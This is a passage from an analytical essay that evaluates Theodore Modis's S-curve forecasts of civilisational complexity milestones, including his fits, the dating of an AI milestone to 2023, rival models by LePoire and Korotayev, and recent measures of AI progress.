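Nobody has compiled a complete list of Modis's forecasts. He made many thousands of fits, published a small fraction of them, and chose most of the cases he later reviewed. The forecasts above are not a random sample either. Some are well known because a critic attacked them, and others can be scored only because he printed the numbers. A hit rate would mainly reflect how the cases were picked. By contrast, Mullins, who studied forecasting accuracy for the consultancy Bryce, set out to verify at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten or more years before comparing methods.

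Many of his best-known claims have no outcome to check, so they can't be scored as forecasts, however well the curves fit. He ran a curve backwards to estimate that about fifteen attempts to explore the West, give or take three, had failed before Columbus, the first around 1340. According to a Publishers Weekly review of *Predictions*, he also suggested that Mozart may have exhausted his creative potential by the time he died at 35.

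Modis deserves credit for revisiting his forecasts. He published *An S-Shaped Adventure* in 2014 to compare the predictions of his 1992 book with what had happened since. Forecasters generally avoid such comparisons, as The Innovation Show's *An S Shaped Adventure 1 with Theodore Modis* points out. Modis can also be blunt about failures. Marchetti's model of how energy sources replace one another had described a century of data, and its supporters long dismissed deviations from it as temporary. In the energy paper, Modis reprinted Marchetti's graph with the newer data added and wrote that the description was "unquestionably no longer valid".

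## The claim that the rate of change peaked around the turn of the millennium

Modis's forecast for civilisation has the same form as his forecasts for computers and oil, but no statistical office publishes data to check it against. It predicts that the complexity added by each milestone will rise and then fall, and Modis calculates that complexity from the dates of events he selects. The forecast faced no clear test for twenty years, until he added AI to his list of milestones.

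### Two curves through the same 27 points

In 2002 Modis fitted both a logistic life cycle and an exponential to the 27 complexity jumps he had calculated from his thirteen lists of events.

| Curve | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Modis's confidence level | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic life cycle | 20.2 | 24 | 70% | milestone 27.89, about 1990 |
| Exponential | 28.3 | 25 | 30% | none |

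The degrees of freedom are the number of points minus the number of fitted parameters, and random errors alone should produce a chi-square of about that size. Modis's percentages measure goodness of fit, not the chance that each curve is true. If the exponential were the right curve, random errors would cause a misfit at least this large about 30 percent of the time. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when that figure falls below 5 percent, so they would reject neither curve here.

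A direct comparison of the curves gives Modis more support. The exponential is the special case of the life cycle in which the midpoint is infinitely far away. Allowing a finite midpoint lowers chi-square by 8.1, and if the exponential were true, an improvement that large would happen by chance less than once in 200 tries. But this calculation requires correct error estimates. Modis estimated each milestone's error from the spread within its cluster. The clusters of the last hundred years had only one entry each, so he gave them the average error of the others, a choice he called arbitrary. He also warned that chi-square left out the errors from disputed dates and from treating all milestones as equally important.

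The recent points matter most for choosing between the curves. In 2022 Modis wrote that the exponential and the logistic fit the data about equally well except at the latest point, where the exponential is too high. That point is the jump for the milestone of 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy), and its value depends on the 45 years between that milestone and the Internet. The exponential implies a gap of about 29 years, and the logistic about 42. If the true error on this point were twice as large, the point would contribute a quarter as much to chi-square.

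The evidence for a peak in the rate of change over the history of the universe came largely from a single gap, which ended in 1995. Of the thirteen lists, only Carl Sagan's and Modis's own covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought the calendar format had distorted Sagan's.

Modis found some support in a list of 13 events by Richard Coren, which a reviewer had suggested to him. A logistic fit to Coren's list had its midpoint around 1860, which Modis called exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though he added that it must be partly luck. The 130-year difference is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but it is large for judging whether change is slowing now, since the gaps between events on Modis's own list kept shrinking after 1860.

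### The forecasts and their first twenty years

The gaps in the next table come from the 2002 paper. The dates come from the 2022 paper, where Modis counts from the Internet milestone in 1995. In 2002 he counted from 2000, so the dates in that paper were about five years later.

| Milestone | Gap before it, logistic | Date, logistic | Gap before it, exponential | Date, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
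| 29 | 38 years | 2033 | 13.4 years | 2009 |
| 30 | 45 years | 2078 | 6.3 years | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 years | 2146 | 3.0 years | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 years | 2270 | 1.4 years | 2020 |
| 33 | 245 years | 2515 | 0.7 years | 2021 |

On the exponential curve, all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. Modis thought this absurd, because people still alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever happen, and he counted it as a second argument for the logistic. This is a good argument against exponential growth that never slows, but not against growth that starts to slow a few milestones later than he thought.

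In a 2020 update, Modis pointed out that the exponential would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. By 2022 he counted five missing milestones and saw no reason to revise his conclusion. Their absence counts against the fitted exponential. It supports the logistic much less, because many other patterns also imply no milestone between 1995 and 2021, including one in which the gap between milestones stays at 45 years.

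### AI arrives ten years early

In the 2022 paper, Modis suggested that the milestone he forecast for 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. In 2025 he instead counted the emergence of AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast.

The actual gap was therefore 28 years, which is closer to 38 than to 13.4, so the logistic gave the better forecast. But the result depends on the date chosen for AI. Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects significantly, which makes 2023 reasonable, since ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. If he had chosen 2012, when deep learning made its breakthrough in image recognition, or any year up to 2020, the exponential forecast would have been closer.

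The claim of a peak did worse than the date. By Modis's latest dates, the gap between milestones fell from 46 years to 28 with the Internet, so milestones were still getting closer together. The 2002 logistic allowed for some further shortening, but only to a minimum of about 38 years, at the top of the curve. The Internet's jump is about a third higher than that maximum. By Modis's own measure, change after 1995 was faster than at the peak he had dated to 1990.

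Modis responded by fitting a new curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire and leaving out earlier ones because they hardly affect the fit. The new midpoint is at milestone 13.75, three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or about 2016. The ceiling rose 41 percent, from 0.1375 to 0.1945. The two ceilings are comparable because in both papers a jump is roughly 1 divided by the gap in years. His rule of thumb allows a 20 percent error for a half-complete curve, and he took the 2002 curve to be half complete.

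Modis emphasises that the new bell curve is as wide as the old one and that the Internet is now slightly before the peak instead of on it. He considers his 2002 conclusion that "we are sitting on top of the world" reinforced. But the fitted peak has moved with the end of the data. The last jump belonged to milestone 27 in the 2002 fit, which peaked at 27.89, and to milestone 13 in the 2025 fit, which peaked at 13.75. Neither fit includes any points from beyond its peak, and each puts the peak at about the time of writing. Sandberg and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they refitted a logistic to a simulated epidemic that was still growing.

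The decline is still untested. AI's jump depends on the date of the next milestone, which Modis now expects in 2050 to 2052. In 2022 he expected the second milestone after the Internet in 2078. The 2050 to 2052 date implies a gap of 27 to 29 years, about the same as the last one. Only the gap after that, which he forecasts at 35 to 40 years, would be clearly longer. Nobody will be able to confirm such a slowdown before about 2085, although a new milestone well before 2050 would count against it.

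### Who chooses the milestones

In his 2012 chapter, Modis recalled being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. His objection is reasonable, but leaving Facebook out mattered a great deal. It opened to the general public in 2006, 11 years after the Internet milestone, and would have given the exponential curve roughly the milestone it was missing. The 2025 list includes social media as part of the AI milestone of 2023.

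Other choices would favour Modis. Adding the microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, would split the 46 years between the transistor and the Internet into gaps of 22 and 24 years. The 28 years before AI would then look like the start of a slowdown. Either change is reasonable, and with so few recent milestones, one addition is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Modis has tried to reduce his own influence on the list. For the 2025 paper he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists looked at the list and suggested one or two additions each, and he took this as tacit approval of the rest. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 entries, which Modis checked and edited. The remaining lists, by Sagan, the laureate Paul Boyer, and Modis with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, come from the 2002 study. They are too old to include the AI of 2023, so that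 entry must have come from ChatGPT, the scientists' suggestions or Modis's own judgement.

He also repeated the fit with only the 56 entries for events that appear at least twice in the data. The midpoint moved only from 13.75 to 13.71, so minor events have little effect on it. The second fit isn't an independent check, because its 56 entries come from the same 128.

The assumption of equal importance also prevents the method from registering an exceptionally large milestone. By Modis's definition, if AI were three times as important as the Internet and the next milestone took just as long to follow it, AI's jump would be three times as high. Because he treats the two as equally important, he would record the same jump for both. A very powerful technology can therefore raise the curve only by making the next milestone arrive sooner. In his 2026 paper, Modis calls the method a "heuristic indicator"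 rather than a precise measure.

In his 2012 chapter, over the editor's vehement objections, Modis himself raised the possibility that there has been no acceleration. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so milestones would seem to cluster near the present to observers in any century. In 2025 he replied that the most important events are likely to be remembered however long ago they happened, and that the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for people to have forgotten anything so important.

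The second reply is fairly convincing about forgetting, but six milestones provide only five known jumps, so the 700,000 years of history on the graph contribute very little to the location of the peak. On his latest dates, the gaps between these six are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps stopped shortening only once, between the two of 46 years, and the shortening resumed with AI.

### Other readings of the same dates

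Kurzweil took Modis's milestones as evidence of an approaching singularity. David LePoire, a researcher who models long-term history, writes in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that the accumulated complexity they represent could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence of events leading to a singularity.

His own model combines the two. With y as the share of the eventual total and k as a constant, growth follows

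y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

Early on, y is small and growth is close to ky², which is faster than exponential and would reach infinity at a definite date if it continued. The factor (1 − y)² later brings growth to a halt. LePoire also points out that a slowdown might feel mild at first, because if the midpoint was in 2000, the twenty-first century would mirror the twentieth, with progress still rapid but no longer accelerating.

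Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, refitted the milestones that Modis and Kurzweil had used with a hyperbola, a curve on which the rate of change is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date. With y as the number of milestones per year and t as the calendar year, his result is

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9989 (1 would mean no deviation). Korotayev, a Moscow researcher who studies long-term social trends, had many doubts about how the milestones were chosen and dated. He began to take the milestones seriously after finding nearly the same curve, with a singularity in 2027, in a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently.

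The agreement with Panov is evidence that the long acceleration isn't just Modis's invention, but the R² is much weaker evidence. In the same paper, Korotayev discusses a list of events after the Big Bang, each vastly later than the one before, and notes that defining complexity as one divided by the gap between events produces a hyperbola whatever the data. He says this only about that list, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to gaps that shrink rapidly towards the present.

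Korotayev does not expect a singularity in 2029. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population, which by their formula would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth left that curve in the early 1970s and has slowed since. Korotayev thinks that technological and economic change has also begun to slow, decades before the curve's singularity. This agrees with Modis's conclusion, but the milestones do not show this slowdown. Korotayev bases his view on the comparison with population and on growth studies from 2020 or earlier.

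### AI as the last steep climb

In May 2026 Modis described AI as the final "steep" climb of the curve. He expects the milestone around 2050 to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and to add less complexity than AI. At one point he calls the later descent inevitable, but elsewhere in the paper he says it is still an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

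Several measures of recent change do not depend on chosen milestones. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many AI tests into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of four measures, including METR's time horizons and an index of mathematical ability, found a similar acceleration in some measures other than this index. AI progress has therefore sped up since the date of Modis's new peak. But the index measures performance on tests, not change in society, and a point on the scale has no natural meaning.

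OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) bears more directly on whether AI will bring the next milestone forward. It measures how much coding agents, AI systems that program by themselves, speed up research inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The success rates are the company's estimates for its own agents, and the task lengths are also estimates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central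 to AI development".

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a broader measure than either of these because it covers the whole economy. In the United States it has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1940s, and sustained growth well above that rate would suggest that AI was transforming the economy. Such growth could take a long time to appear. The gains from electric motors came late because American factories took decades to reorganise around them.

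None of this settles whether a decline will follow, because Modis also expects the present climb to be steep. It matters more whether AI that does research breaks his condition of natural circumstances, which is that only types of events already in the data will occur. He could answer that AI is the same type of tool as writing, the printing press and the scientific method, which also sped up later discoveries and whose effects are already in the curve.

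His own explanation for the peak makes that answer harder to defend. In the 2025 and 2026 papers, Modis notes that world population grew fastest in 1997 and that its curve runs 23 to 25 years ahead of his complexity curve, which is about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute something new. He says this does not prove causation, but he finds it plausible that slower population growth leads to slower innovation. The link holds only as long as new ideas have to come from people. A printing press spreads ideas but still needs authors, whereas an AI system that chooses and carries out its own research would add to the supply of researchers without a birth or a 25-year wait. OpenAI's agents do not yet do this, but if they start to, that will be a type of event his data do not contain.
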